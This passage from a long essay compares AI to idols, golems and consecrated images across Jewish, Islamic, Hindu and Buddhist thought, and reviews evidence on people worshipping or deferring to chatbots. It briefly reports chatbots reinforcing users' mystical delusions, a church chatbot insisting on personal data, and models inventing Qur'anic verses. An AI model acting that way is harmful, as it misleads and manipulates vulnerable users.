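Today's models are also much better than a golem at interpreting what people mean. A chatbot that controlled the taps would infer that someone who asks for full barrels does not want them to overflow. The problem of literal obedience now arises mainly in training, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, whether or not it is what the developers intended. Wiener's advice about purposes therefore applies more to the developers who decide what to reward than to the person typing a request.

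The old instructions for undoing a golem have no good equivalent in AI. Developers cannot run a model's training backwards to remove one bad habit and leave everything else as it was. They can delete the model, but if other people have copied it, the copies will still work.

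## Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist views of made objects of worship

In the Qur'an's version of the golden calf story, the calf makes a noise. Şahin and Gültekin report in *The Interaction of Religion and Robotics and al-Sāmirī's Calf* that the Turkish scholar Meral thinks it resembled a golem. Muslims, like Jews and Christians, tell the story as a warning. But many Hindus and Buddhists bow to statues every day and have rules for doing it properly. If comparing AI to an idol works only for people who think God has forbidden images, the comparison should mean little to these Hindus and Buddhists.

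### Al-Samiri's calf

Shirk means treating anything as God's partner or equal, and Muslims regard it as the gravest sin. It is the opposite of *tawhid*, the belief that God is one. People can commit shirk without a statue, for instance by crediting a star with powers that belong to God.

The calf story appears in chapters 7 and 20 of the Qur'an. Moses goes up the mountain for thirty days and stays ten more. God tells him that a man called al-Samiri has led his people astray. *Will you explain "the incident of Samiri's making a statue"*, published by Questions on Islam, reproduces a translation in which the people say they had to carry "the weight of the ornaments" and threw them into the fire at al-Samiri's suggestion. He then brought out the image of a calf, which seemed to low, and they said, "This is your god, and the god of Moses".

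Aaron is innocent in this version. He warns the people that the calf is a test, and they reply that they will keep worshipping it until Moses comes back. When Moses questions him, al-Samiri says that he saw what the others did not and took a handful "from the traces of the Messenger". Commentators usually take this to mean dust from the hoofprints of the angel Gabriel's horse, though some think al-Samiri was admitting that he had thrown away Moses' example. Moses sends him away to live as an outcast, burns the calf and scatters it in the sea.

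God asks why the people could not see that the calf "could not return them a word" and could not harm or help them. In chapter 7 he adds that it could not guide them to the right path. Ibn Katheer, in *Quran 20:85 Surah TaHa ayat 85 Tafsir Ibn Katheer in English*, explains that the calf did not respond when people spoke to it, so the test is whether a thing can reply, and lowing is not a reply. He also quotes Ibn Abbas, a cousin of Muhammad, who said the sound was only wind passing through the statue from behind. According to quran.is, most commentators thought the calf showed signs of life. Both groups agreed that it was not a god, and being alive would not have made it one, as with Daniel's dragon.

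Chatbots complicate this test because they can answer people, and AI systems can also help and harm them. But in these verses God gives reasons why the calf was not a god, and doesn't say that anything able to answer must be one. Al-Samiri could answer questions, and nobody worshipped him for it. Elsewhere in the Qur'an, Abraham considers a star, the moon and the sun as possible lords and rejects each of them because it sets, and the same reasoning would rule out a machine that stops when the electricity fails.

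The point about guidance is harder to dismiss, because people do ask chatbots how to live. Muslim scholars have argued about this much more than about whether anyone will worship a computer.

### A tool or a god

Şahin and Gültekin ask whether al-Samiri's calf was an early "theomorphic robot", a term the roboticist Gabriele Trovato and his colleagues coined for a robot modelled on something divine. The ten design principles published by Trovato's group include starting from an object that people already hold sacred, getting religious authorities to approve the robot, adding holy material such as a relic, and hiding the cables and buttons so that users don't feel in control.

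The calf follows most of these principles. Egyptians revered bulls, the metal may have contained dust from an angel's horse, al-Samiri's followers invoked the name of Moses, and nobody could see a pipe. It did not have the recommended lights and touch sensors. Trovato's group also says that a robot should reflect the divine without imitating it, but Şahin and Gültekin object that nobody knows where that limit lies. Their objection is serious because hiding the controls makes a machine seem holier whatever its designer intends.

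Şahin and Gültekin conclude that the Qur'an condemns the divinity people gave the calf, not the calf itself. They think Moses burned it to attack its meaning. This reading is a little strained, because he also destroyed the calf, though burning it did show that it wasn't a god. On their view, Muslims may use robots as tools. The medieval engineer al-Jazari built a mechanical peacock that poured water for washing before prayer, while one figure came out with soap and another with a towel. In Iran, robots now help teach children to pray. Other Muslims are wary of any humanlike machine, because Muhammad said that angels do not enter a house where there are images.

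In *The Future and the Artificial*, Yaqub Chaudhary (2024), a visiting scholar at Cambridge, uses the story of the golden calf to criticise AI. He compares the melted jewellery to the human work that goes into language models, a comparison Marc Cleiren later made too. Chaudhary calls what the models produce "empty vocalisations", like the lowing of the calf. He also likens AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes look like living snakes, because companies keep the data centres and the human workers behind AI out of sight. He is right that much of the labour is hidden, but "empty" poorly describes what AlphaEvolve produced.

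Chaudhary wants people to be able to refuse AI without suffering for it. That demand would be reasonable even if nobody venerated the technology, since someone who must talk to a chatbot before seeing a doctor has lost direct access to a doctor.

Salem (2025), in *Intelligence Without a Soul*, calls AGI "a technological idol" and connects it with injustice, citing among other examples software in American courts that labelled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white ones. The essay opens at an investment forum in Riyadh, where Saudi officials welcomed Donald Trump and Elon Musk, so its criticism is partly directed at other Muslims. Salem argues that intelligence without a soul is not intelligence, and that a system trained on flawed records of human behaviour can never be corrected. The examples are more convincing than this argument, because a court could compare the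 software's predictions with what defendants went on to do, and correct them, without settling whether software has a soul. Salem advises mosque leaders to reach the technology workers in their congregations and encourage them to join unions, which could then refuse to build harmful products.

### Who may speak for God

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (2025), Mohammed Gamal Abdelnour, who teaches at al-Azhar University in Cairo, asks whether reverence for AI could become shirk. He answers that using an intelligent tool is not shirk, and that much of the fear comes from science fiction. In his view, the danger begins when people treat a machine's answers as absolute moral guidance or as a verdict on their fate, for example when they ask it whom to marry. He compares this with what the eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali called "hidden shirk", which means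 relying on something other than God in matters of ultimate concern. Hidden shirk is close to idolatry as Luther defined it, and is equally hard for an outsider to detect.

Muslim scholars also disagree about how powerful AI could become. Bakar (2026), in *Tawḥīdic Epistemology and Cognitive Science*, says AI can never equal the total intelligence of its human creator. In *The threshold theory of AI*, Tengku Sembok (2025), a computer scientist at the same Malaysian university, takes "God-like AI" seriously enough to warn that misunderstanding it might lead to shirk. Yusuf Çelik goes further in *Answering Divine Love*, expecting a superintelligence to exceed people in intelligence and power. As Abdelnour summarizes him, Çelik thinks people would still be distinctive because they can respond to God's love through weakness and moral struggle.

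Bakar's claim is hard to test because he includes the intelligence of prophets in the total. But Muslims can avoid shirk even if he is wrong. They already believe in angels, who are far stronger than humans, without worshipping them.

The main Islamic legal bodies have said little about idols. In May 2025 the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which advises 57 mostly Muslim states on religious law, met in Doha and issued *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The council ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions, including that the purpose must be lawful and that the technology must not insult religions or threaten security. The resolution does not mention shirk, the sin of associating anything with God.

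Jurists worry more about machines issuing fatwas. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a question about Islamic law, and the person who asked is free to reject it. The scholar is called a mufti. Fazal, in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, recalls that the medieval jurist al-Qarafi compared the mufti to a translator of God's speech. So a machine that issued fatwas would be more like Maimonides' false prophets, who announced what God wanted, than like the golden calf.

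At a conference in Cairo in August 2025, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazeer Ayyad, warned that programmed muftis could replace scholars, and said that fatwa councils should supervise such systems instead of leaving them to technology companies. His predecessor, Shawqi Allam, had told the Fiqh Academy that a mufti may use AI for research but may not let a robot issue the ruling. Allam's reasons are mostly about ability. He says a robot cannot properly understand a particular case or allow for local custom and changing times. Better systems could weaken these reasons. Fazal instead criticizes today's muftis for too often treating fatwas as a kind of calculation, which is work a machine might take over.

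AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues make a better argument in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the Yaqeen Institute, an American research organization. They admit that for many Muslims the alternative to a chatbot is no guidance at all. They also accept that the newest models rarely invent citations, but say that the errors are now plausible misapplications of the law, which are harder to spot. They argue that a scholar can explain how he reached a ruling and must answer for it to God and the community, whereas nobody is accountable in this way for a model's ruling. This would still be true if the model gave better rulings than he did. The argument is their reply to critics who say that human scholars are "programmed" too, by their teachers.

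They would therefore let AI pass on settled rulings but not apply them to anyone's personal circumstances. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A diabetic who asks a chatbot whether she may break her fast needs both a settled ruling and a judgement about her own health, and the chatbot will usually offer both in one reply.

They also describe how, when radio reached Saudi Arabia, some scholars heard voices without bodies and suspected the devil. King Abdulaziz had reciters in Mecca read the Qur'an on air while the scholars listened in Riyadh, 850 kilometres away, which helped win them over. This demonstration would work less well for a chatbot. A radio repeats the reciter's words, but AbuTaleb and colleagues note that language models have made up Qur'anic verses.

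### How a deity comes to be in an image

A murti is an image in which Hindus believe a deity is present after a rite of consecration called *prana pratishtha*, roughly "establishing the breath of life". The rite varies by region and sect, but priests generally purify the image, invite the deity into it with sacred words, touch the parts of its body and open its eyes, sometimes by painting in the pupils. In a temple, priests then wake the deity each morning, bathe and dress it, and offer it food. Worshippers come for *darshan*, which means seeing the deity and being seen by it.

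The deity's presence in an image can be temporary. For the autumn festival of Durga, artisans in Bengal make an image of the goddess from straw and river clay. Priests call her into it, and people worship her for several days. The priests then bid her farewell, and a crowd carries the image to the river and sinks it, believing that she has already left.

Isaiah mocked a man who burned half a log and prayed to the rest. A Hindu could agree with him that wood is only wood and that no carver can make a god. Hindu worshippers believe that the deity existed long before the image was carved and has accepted an invitation to be present in it. Judah Halevi thought the makers of the golden calf went wrong by acting without God's command. His view is much closer to the Hindu question of who may make the deity present, and by what means. But he would have been horrified to see anyone offer food to the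 cherubim, as Hindus do to their consecrated images.

Hindus disagree about worshipping images. In the nineteenth century, two reform movements, the Brahmo Samaj and the Arya Samaj, rejected the practice. Followers of Advaita, a school of philosophy, hold that ultimate reality has no form, and many of them think images help people come to understand this.

### Fifteen Hindus on generative AI

Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, interviewed ten Hindu men and five Hindu women in Bangladesh about AI that produces text, pictures and video. Participants were aged 25 to 63, and all practised Hinduism and knew something about such AI. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, Facebook groups and local contacts, spoke with each for about forty minutes over Zoom, and sorted the transcripts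 by theme. They say their results do not generalize, which is right for a small sample recruited this way.

Several participants found AI useful. A 52-year-old woman who had never studied the scriptures closely asked it for verses relevant to her troubles at the office. A 31-year-old man used it as a "loophole". As a non-Brahmin, he was not supposed to touch certain holy books under caste rules, but he could ask a chatbot what was in them. A 29-year-old man liked image generators because a worshipper who meditates on a chosen deity needs a clear picture in mind, and few people can paint. However, he was upset by a picture of a pale Rama, because the scriptures describe Rama as dark.

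These participants accepted new pictures of the gods, though they argued about whether the pictures were faithful. They objected most strongly when a deity talked. One man described videos in which Krishna advises teenagers in love, saying things that do not appear in the *Gita*, the scripture that records his teaching. The man and his friends used to laugh at false quotations that people posted, calling them the "Instagram Gita". Now that Krishna seems to speak for himself, the man said, laughing "feels like you are laughing at the deity".

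The man who liked image generators thought talking deities came close to blasphemy. He said that an encounter with a deity comes after years of discipline, and that an app cannot supply one on demand. This is stricter than ordinary temple practice, where anyone in the queue may have *darshan*. But temple visitors rely on a priest who has performed the consecration rite, and no one has invited Krishna into the app. The man did not mention consecration, so this is only one possible reading of his objection.

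A third man had tried a *Gita* chatbot and found its answers confident and generic. In the scripture, Krishna knows the warrior Arjuna from many previous lives, but the chatbot had no information about the man. More accurate quotations would not resolve this complaint, because it is about the lack of a relationship.

Some of the talking gods were plainly fraudulent. Participants had seen videos on Facebook in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens viewers with years of bad luck unless they share the clip. People used to spread such threats on leaflets, but the videos add the goddess's face and voice. A 25-year-old woman said that devotion should rest on love and that these videos turned it into a transaction.

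Participants also questioned which version of Hinduism the chatbots presented. One thought their answers favoured stories about humanlike gods and neglected the formless God. Another asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, but it gave her information about Rama. A man who asked about caste got an answer about "qualities and duties" that did not match the inherited ranks he knew in Bangladesh.

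Das and colleagues recommend that developers keep religious chatbots from speaking as a god in the first person, and say that an "AI-generated" label is not enough. The recommendation seems sensible, but they sometimes write as if they had learned what "Hindu ethics" requires. Their study had fifteen participants, a few of whom supplied most of the quotations about divine presence. A priest in Varanasi or a member of the Arya Samaj might set different limits on these chatbots.

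### Mindar and the burning Buddha

Buddhists do not believe in a creator god whom a statue could rival. Many believe in gods, but think that gods die and are reborn like everyone else. The Buddha taught that suffering comes from craving, and that people go on craving because they are deluded about the world and especially about themselves. A Buddhist who saw someone bowing to a machine would therefore have more reason to ask how the worship affected that person's mind than whether it dishonoured a god.

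A Zen story resembles Isaiah's joke about the woodworker. One freezing night the Chinese monk Danxia takes a wooden Buddha from a temple hall and burns it to keep warm. When the keeper scolds him, Danxia pokes at the ashes and says he is looking for the relics that remain after a holy man's cremation. The keeper says that a wooden Buddha has no relics, and Danxia replies that he might as well burn the other two statues, then. Danxia wants the keeper to stop clinging, even to the Buddha, whereas Isaiah wanted the woodworker to turn to the true God.

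Most Buddhists offer flowers and incense to their statues, and many temples hold a ceremony to open a new statue's eyes. Pure Land Buddhists, who are numerous in Japan, rely on the power of a Buddha called Amida to save them, a kind of trust that Luther reserved for God. So the view that all reliance on outside help is attachment represents only part of the Buddhist tradition.

In 2019 Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, introduced a preaching robot called Mindar, hoping to attract younger people. Mindar represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. A bodhisattva is a being who seeks awakening for the sake of everyone. Şahin and Gültekin describe the robot as 195 centimetres tall, with a metal body and silicone skin on its face, neck and hands. Priests pray and prostrate themselves in front of it because they believe it embodies Kannon's spirit. In the Lotus Sutra, one of the most widely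 read Buddhist scriptures, Kannon takes whatever form will help a particular listener, so a believer has no obvious reason to rule out a robot.

Western writers have compared Mindar to Frankenstein's monster, but at its launch it only recited a fixed sermon. It could speak but not reply, so it would have failed the Qur'an's test. Trovato's group does not count it as theomorphic because its makers did not base it on sacred art. The priests still bowed to it, which suggests that a community's teaching can matter more than an object's design.

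Buddhists have also used robots that nobody worships. In Japan, a robed robot called Pepper chants scriptures and beats a drum at funerals for families who cannot find or afford a priest. At a Chinese monastery, a small robot monk named Xian'er answers questions about Buddhism and daily life. The question about these robots is whether a machine may do a priest's job, which is similar to the question the muftis considered.

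The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori argued that robots have Buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening. Some East Asian Buddhists have said the same of plants and stones, while others limit Buddha-nature to beings that can feel. Mori's view gives no special reason to revere AI, because it implies that even the simplest factory robot has Buddha-nature. Researchers sometimes cite such ideas to explain why Japan has welcomed robots. Şahin and Gültekin mention that one of these researchers, Frederic Kaplan, warned that neither "Japanese" nor "Western" culture is defined well enough for a systematic comparison.

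Most Buddhists could not share Salem and Leo XIV's objection that AI lacks a soul, because the Buddha denied that people have a permanent soul either. They could still ask whether a machine feels anything, and whether its users are deceiving themselves about it. They would also object to Ray Kurzweil's hope of merging with AI to defeat death, on the ground that someone who wants to preserve himself forever is clinging to what makes him suffer, rather than that he is competing with God.

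### What depends on the ban on images

The objection that people made an object of worship is much weaker outside the religions that forbid images. A Muslim can raise it against anyone who treats AI as divine. But Hindus know that an artisan made the image of Durga, and the Buddhist priests at Kodaiji know that engineers built the robot Mindar. If a Hindu community came to believe that a deity had accepted an invitation into a robot, its members would argue about whether the priest had performed the rite correctly, and the fact that people built the robot would not settle the matter.

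The objection to a false voice also applies to AI. The muftis do not want a machine to say what God commands, and the Bangladeshi interviewees did not want one to say what Krishna thinks. Neither objection depends on a ban on statues. Zen Buddhists have less reason to object because they have no revealed commands to protect, though they would probably also be annoyed if a company used Kannon's face to sell subscriptions.

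These traditions also worry about misplaced reliance, but the proposed remedies differ. If a widow consulted a chatbot about every decision and panicked when it went offline, A. G. Elrod would tell her to put her final trust in God, and Abdelnour would say much the same. A Hindu teacher might send her to a guru who knows her. Danxia might tell her to notice the panic and ask what she was afraid of losing.

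## Evidence that people worship or defer to AI

A widow who panics when her chatbot goes offline clearly depends on it, but her panic doesn't show that she worships it. Researchers have to separate four kinds of behaviour to find out how far the idol comparison describes what people do.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to forgive his brother. If he treats the answer as one opinion among several, he is relying on the chatbot in the ordinary way. If he asks what Jesus or the Qur'an would have him do, he is using it for spiritual consultation. If he follows the answer without weighing it, he is deferring to the chatbot. He worships it only if he gives it the devotion believers give a god, for instance by praying to it or believing it governs his fate.

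Evidence of worship would include prayers, offerings or rites addressed to the AI system itself, or a sincere statement that it is divine. Surveys and usage records can show whether people consult AI on spiritual matters. Deference is harder to detect, because people who follow good advice look the same whether or not they thought about it first. A better test is to give people bad advice that they could recognize as bad and count how many follow it. People who use the system but catch its mistakes rely on it without deferring to it.

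### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who built self-driving cars at Google and then Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015. It got little attention until Wired wrote about it in 2017. According to its founding papers, the church's purpose was to realize and worship "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". Levandowski told Wired that he planned to write a gospel called The Manual, and asked what people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, if not a god.

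Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a German Catholic festival, describes the plan as a kind of bargain. People with technical skills would build their own deity and worship it, but they would also make clear to it that they had created it and expect some gratitude in return. Levandowski told Wired he hoped the machine would regard human beings as its "beloved elders". He seems to have wanted a god that would treat people kindly after it took charge, whereas the Israelites at Sinai wanted a guide.

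Levandowski's church is the clearest case of someone setting out to worship AI, though the AI he meant to worship did not exist yet. It is unclear whether anyone joined him. The church expected to collect $1,500 in membership fees for 2017, which suggests it expected few members unless the fee was very low. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave the remaining money, about $175,000, to a civil rights fund.

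In November 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving the church and that "a couple thousand people" were already involved. That is his own figure, and involvement doesn't necessarily include prayer. Even if all of them worshipped AI, there would be only about one of them for every 450,000 of the 900 million people who were using ChatGPT every week by early 2026.

### People who think a chatbot has awakened

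More people have come to see something spiritual in a chatbot through private conversations with it. An early case was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. According to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), he thought LaMDA felt compassion for humanity, and he had been teaching it to meditate. Google fired him, and he said the company had discriminated against him because of his religion. Lemoine believed LaMDA had an inner life, but in teaching it to meditate he treated it more like a pupil than a god.

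Reports of this kind multiplied in the spring of 2025. Rolling Stone interviewed people whose partners or relatives believed that ChatGPT had revealed cosmic secrets to them or given them a sacred mission. One woman said her partner thought the chatbot was teaching him to talk to God, then that the chatbot was God, and then that he was God himself. His story fits the Vatican's claim that people who worship AI end up worshipping humanity, though the Vatican probably meant this less literally.

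Later that year the researcher Adele Lopez described a loose online movement she called Spiralism. Its members posted messages from their chatbots about spirals, recursion and awakening, and shared prompts that were supposed to wake the same personality in other people's chatbots. Many treated the chatbot as a partner with its own mission, and some campaigned for its rights. A few of the posts sound like scripture, but most of these people seem to have wanted company and a sense of purpose rather than something to worship.

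The models contributed to this. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude talk freely to each other in 2025, most of the conversations turned to cosmic unity or spiritual themes within about thirty exchanges. If a lonely user steers a chatbot slightly towards mysticism, it may therefore readily continue in that direction.

We can't tell from these accounts how common such beliefs are, because journalists look for striking cases. The closest thing to a count is OpenAI's estimate, from October 2025, that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Most of them may have had delusions unrelated to God or AI, and some would have been ill without ChatGPT. The estimate would also miss healthy people who hold unusual religious beliefs.

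### Asking a machine about God

Far more people ask chatbots about existing religions. Cotter, Kanthawala and colleagues call applications that offer religious or spiritual guidance "godbots". The New York Times reported in September 2025 that one of them, Bible Chat, had passed 30 million downloads. Many people never reopen an app they download, but even a tenth of that number would be a thousand times as many people as Levandowski claimed for his church.

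People who use a godbot usually believe in the God they are asking about. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put a talking image of Jesus in its confessional for two months as an art project. About two-thirds of the 230 or so visitors who gave feedback described it as a spiritual experience. Those visitors were probably more enthusiastic than the rest, and a spiritual experience in a chapel may not involve worshipping the computer.

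Some churches run godbots. Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026) describes a conversation between one of its writers and the "Apostle Stephen", a chatbot from the Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria. When the writer asked about congregations in Coventry, the chatbot asked for his name, email address and phone number. He declined, and it told him that collecting them was essential. He compared it to a telesales agent. The apostle's name evidently did not make him defer to the chatbot, though the church may have hoped it would encourage others to do so.

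The Catholic company Longbeard offers a more scholarly product, Magisterium AI, which draws its answers from a library of Church teaching. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026), an Economist article from late August, quotes the company's head as hoping Pope Leo will see its staff "as his soldiers". Longbeard's robots scan old books and manuscripts in Rome for the chatbot to use. The chatbot relies on the Church's authority, so a Catholic who consults it is trusting Church documents as well as the machine. The risk is that users stop distinguishing Church teaching from the chatbot's interpretation of it.

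At Anthropic's private meeting with religious figures, the clergy advised the company about its model, so the meeting is not an example of people letting a model decide questions of faith.

### Religious people and moral advice

Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 American adults in March 2025 and another 347 that September for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026). They balanced both samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics, and asked people how often they prayed, went to services and sought moral advice from a chatbot.

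People who were more religiously active asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Religious activity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and political views.

Religiously active people sought moral advice more often not only from AI but also from thirteen other sources, none of them religious. Considered on its own, this general habit of seeking advice statistically accounted for 81 per cent of the link between religious activity and asking AI in the first survey, and 66 per cent in the second. The link could suggest that the habit of turning to God carries over to machines, which would support the idol comparison, but these people seem to seek advice widely rather than put AI in God's place.

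The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on morals accounted for a smaller part of the link. People who held this belief asked chatbots more often, and in the second survey the belief predicted asking about as well as the general habit did. Respect for authority in general and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike made no clear difference when the researchers considered all the explanations together.

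Zheng and colleagues asked how often people sought advice, not whether they followed it, so their surveys measured consultation rather than deference. They also asked all the questions in one sitting, so the surveys cannot show what caused what. More than half of the participants were Christian, and each survey included only four Muslims.

In other polls, religious Americans sound warier of AI. Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* reports on an American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults in January 2024, in which practising Christians distrusted AI more than the public did. Movieguide's *Christians More Suspicious of Artificial Intelligence, New Survey Reveals* cites Barna, a Christian polling firm, which found that only 8 per cent of Christians were interested in using AI to study the Bible, compared with 4 per cent of everyone else. The results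 are compatible, since people often use things they say they distrust. Chatbots also became much more familiar between early 2024 and late 2025.

### Does thinking about God make people trust machines?

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with a total of 2,462 participants. When thinking about God, participants were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures.

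According to the researchers, this happens because thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. The researchers also tested whether people linked God with AI because both seem mysterious, and found no support for that. On their account, people turned to AI because they doubted other people, not because AI seemed divine.

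The effect has not replicated well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five original experiments that had been run online. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.03. Even a correlation of 0.03 would mean that thoughts of God explain less than a thousandth of the variation in people's choices.

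Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why the effect had disappeared. The title of Karataş and Cutright's (2024) *Reply to Moore et al* names two things the effect might depend on: whether participants followed the instructions to think about God, and what they already thought of AI. That may be right, but an effect that needs such favourable conditions is unlikely to explain much of how people use AI at home. Researchers have also had trouble replicating the claim that reminders of God make people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two replications with 1,104 people that found no sign of this effect.

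The original paper also included data on how 53,563 people in 21 countries used robo-advisers, programs that manage investments. The replication did not test that part. But people in religious countries differ in many ways besides religion, and using a program to pick a fund is ordinary reliance.

### Gods and robots in people's minds

In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) asked whether people think of AI the way they think of gods. They gave 76 French psychology students questions about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals, such as whether they could trust each to take care of them. The students' attitudes to AI and robots were similar and grouped with their attitudes to gods. Their attitudes to humans and animals formed a separate group.

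Attitudes towards gods and machines were similar mainly in negative feelings. Anger and disappointment towards gods accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in the same feelings towards machines, but positive attitudes such as trust, which worship would require, accounted for only 7 per cent. Students who are angry with both God and robots may simply be angry with powerful things they can't argue with.

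In a second experiment, 49 people saw a word or phrase flash on a screen for a quarter of a second and then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. People usually decide faster when the flashed text is related in meaning to the word that follows. The table gives the participants' average response times in milliseconds.

| What flashed first | Religious word | Neutral word | Difference |
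|---|---|---|---|
| Gods | 603 | 662 | 59 |
| AI or robots | 593 | 652 | 59 |
| Humans or animals | 645 | 653 | 8 |
| Control phrase | 660 | 662 | 2 |

In experiments by Spatola and Urbanska, prompts about machines sped up people's recognition of religious words as much as prompts about gods did. This shows only that people associate machines with gods. Reading "fire" may help someone recognize "water" even though they don't confuse the two. Spatola and Urbanska suggest another explanation, that people may group gods and machines together because neither is "like me". Their samples were small, and they ran the experiments before ChatGPT, when most people knew AI from films. Repeating the experiments with people who use chatbots every day would be more informative.

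### When a robot preaches

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* provides some evidence against the idea that people are inclined to treat machines as sacred. Jackson, Yam and colleagues questioned 398 visitors to Kodaiji, a Kyoto temple where priests bow to the robot Mindar. The visitors had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher. Each was paid 1,000 yen and invited to give some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the human, 80 per cent gave something, compared with 68 per cent of those who had heard Mindar. Visitors also rated Mindar as less credible.

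The visitors chose which building to enter, and the two preachers gave different sermons. Only 39 per cent of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of the other preacher's listeners. The gap in donations remained when the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier gifts, but they could not adjust for every difference between the groups.

In an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot gave the sermon on randomly chosen days and a human gave the same sermon on the others. Among the 239 visitors questioned, those who heard the robot gave less money, were less willing to hand out flyers, and rated the preacher more than a point lower for credibility on a five-point scale. The experiment lasted only two weeks, so one or two unusual days could have influenced the result.

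In a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Those who thought AI had written it said they would feel less committed to their faith if they heard it in church, scoring 5.4 out of 10 compared with 6.4 for those who thought a preacher had written it. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small to medium. The researchers found that people gave AI less credit partly because they thought it had no mind and so could not believe what it preached.

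This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that people readily revere machines. But it is limited because the listeners judged the machine as a preacher, whereas the priests at Kodaiji revere Mindar as Kannon.

A separate group led by the same psychologist found signs that machines weaken religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys of two million people in 68 countries with figures on industrial robots. Between 2006 and 2019, the importance of religion fell by about 3 per cent a decade in countries with many robots and barely changed in countries with few. The researchers controlled for wealth and other technology, but this correlation doesn't prove that robots caused the decline. They suggest that people who can solve practical problems with machines have less need to pray about them. If so, people could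 rely on AI for some of what they once asked of God without worshipping it, just as a farmer with a good forecast may stop praying for rain without feeling devotion to the forecast.

### Blessed by the algorithm

Some people talk about AI as if it were a god. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Singler (2020) studied tweets that used that phrase. One traveller, delighted to have an empty row on a long flight, wrote, "I have been blessed by the algorithm". Others used the phrase when a post went viral or an app sent them good jobs. Singler places it alongside more deliberate religious talk, including that of the Turing Church, a small movement that hopes for technological salvation.

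Singler read the tweets closely to see how their writers imagined AI, so there is no effect size. The main difficulty is telling how serious the writers were. In *AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods* (2023), she repeats an objection someone put to her, that nobody would conclude a friend worships jeans because the friend said "those jeans are really blessing you".

A courier whose app determines how much work she gets cannot find out why today was good and yesterday was bad, and "blessed" is a fair description of how that feels. It describes her lack of power over the company that runs the app. She may never have chosen to trust the app, so the phrase is poor evidence that she defers to it or worships it.

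### Would people think a superintelligence infallible?

Tevfik Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, expects deference to AI to grow until it resembles religion. He says that nobody checks a pocket calculator's multiplication, even if the calculator cost a dollar and is unbranded. A superintelligence would earn the same confidence in every subject. It would also seem all-knowing and available everywhere, as people believe God is.

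Uyar then describes a loop in which people see that the system is usually right and give it more authority, and each success makes them more certain that it cannot be wrong. Politicians find the system convenient because it spares them hard choices, and everyone gradually loses the habit of thinking for themselves. He imagines a system that has already prevented wars and now names a hundred people to kill tomorrow for the good of future generations. If the public and its leaders answer that it must know something they don't, they are living in what he calls a "technocratic theocracy".

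Uyar offers no data, and the experiments support only part of his account. People do check a machine's answers less carefully when it is usually right. In a 2026 study, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, let them consult an AI assistant, and secretly made it give wrong answers some of the time. Compared with people working alone, participants scored about 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. They could have worked out the answers themselves, so following the wrong ones counts as deference by the test of bad advice. The ease of asking the assistant was enough to produce this deference, even without a belief that it was infallible.

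The step from competence to moral authority is weaker. The temple visitors did not give a robot a preacher's standing just because it could deliver the sermon. Some of the Americans surveyed by Zheng and colleagues did regard chatbots as moral authorities and asked them for advice more often, but asking for advice is very different from accepting an order to kill. The calculator is also a misleading starting point, because anyone can check a multiplication by hand, but there is no such check for a claim that a killing will benefit people not yet born.

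Wendland tells a story that could give Uyar's view some support. A candidate for mayor in a Tokyo suburb put a robot's face on his posters and promised to let AI make the important decisions. He came third. When journalists asked people in several countries why they might vote for an AI, the respondents compared it with politicians, not with God, and said it would be fairer and less corrupt.

Uyar's proposed remedies are teaching critical thinking, making AI systems explain themselves, and preventing any one company from owning the technology. He takes hope from the decline of traditional religion, which he credits to people questioning authority. But if the research on industrial robots is right, people may be leaving religion partly because they rely on machines, which wouldn't suggest that they will question them.

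### How common each behaviour is

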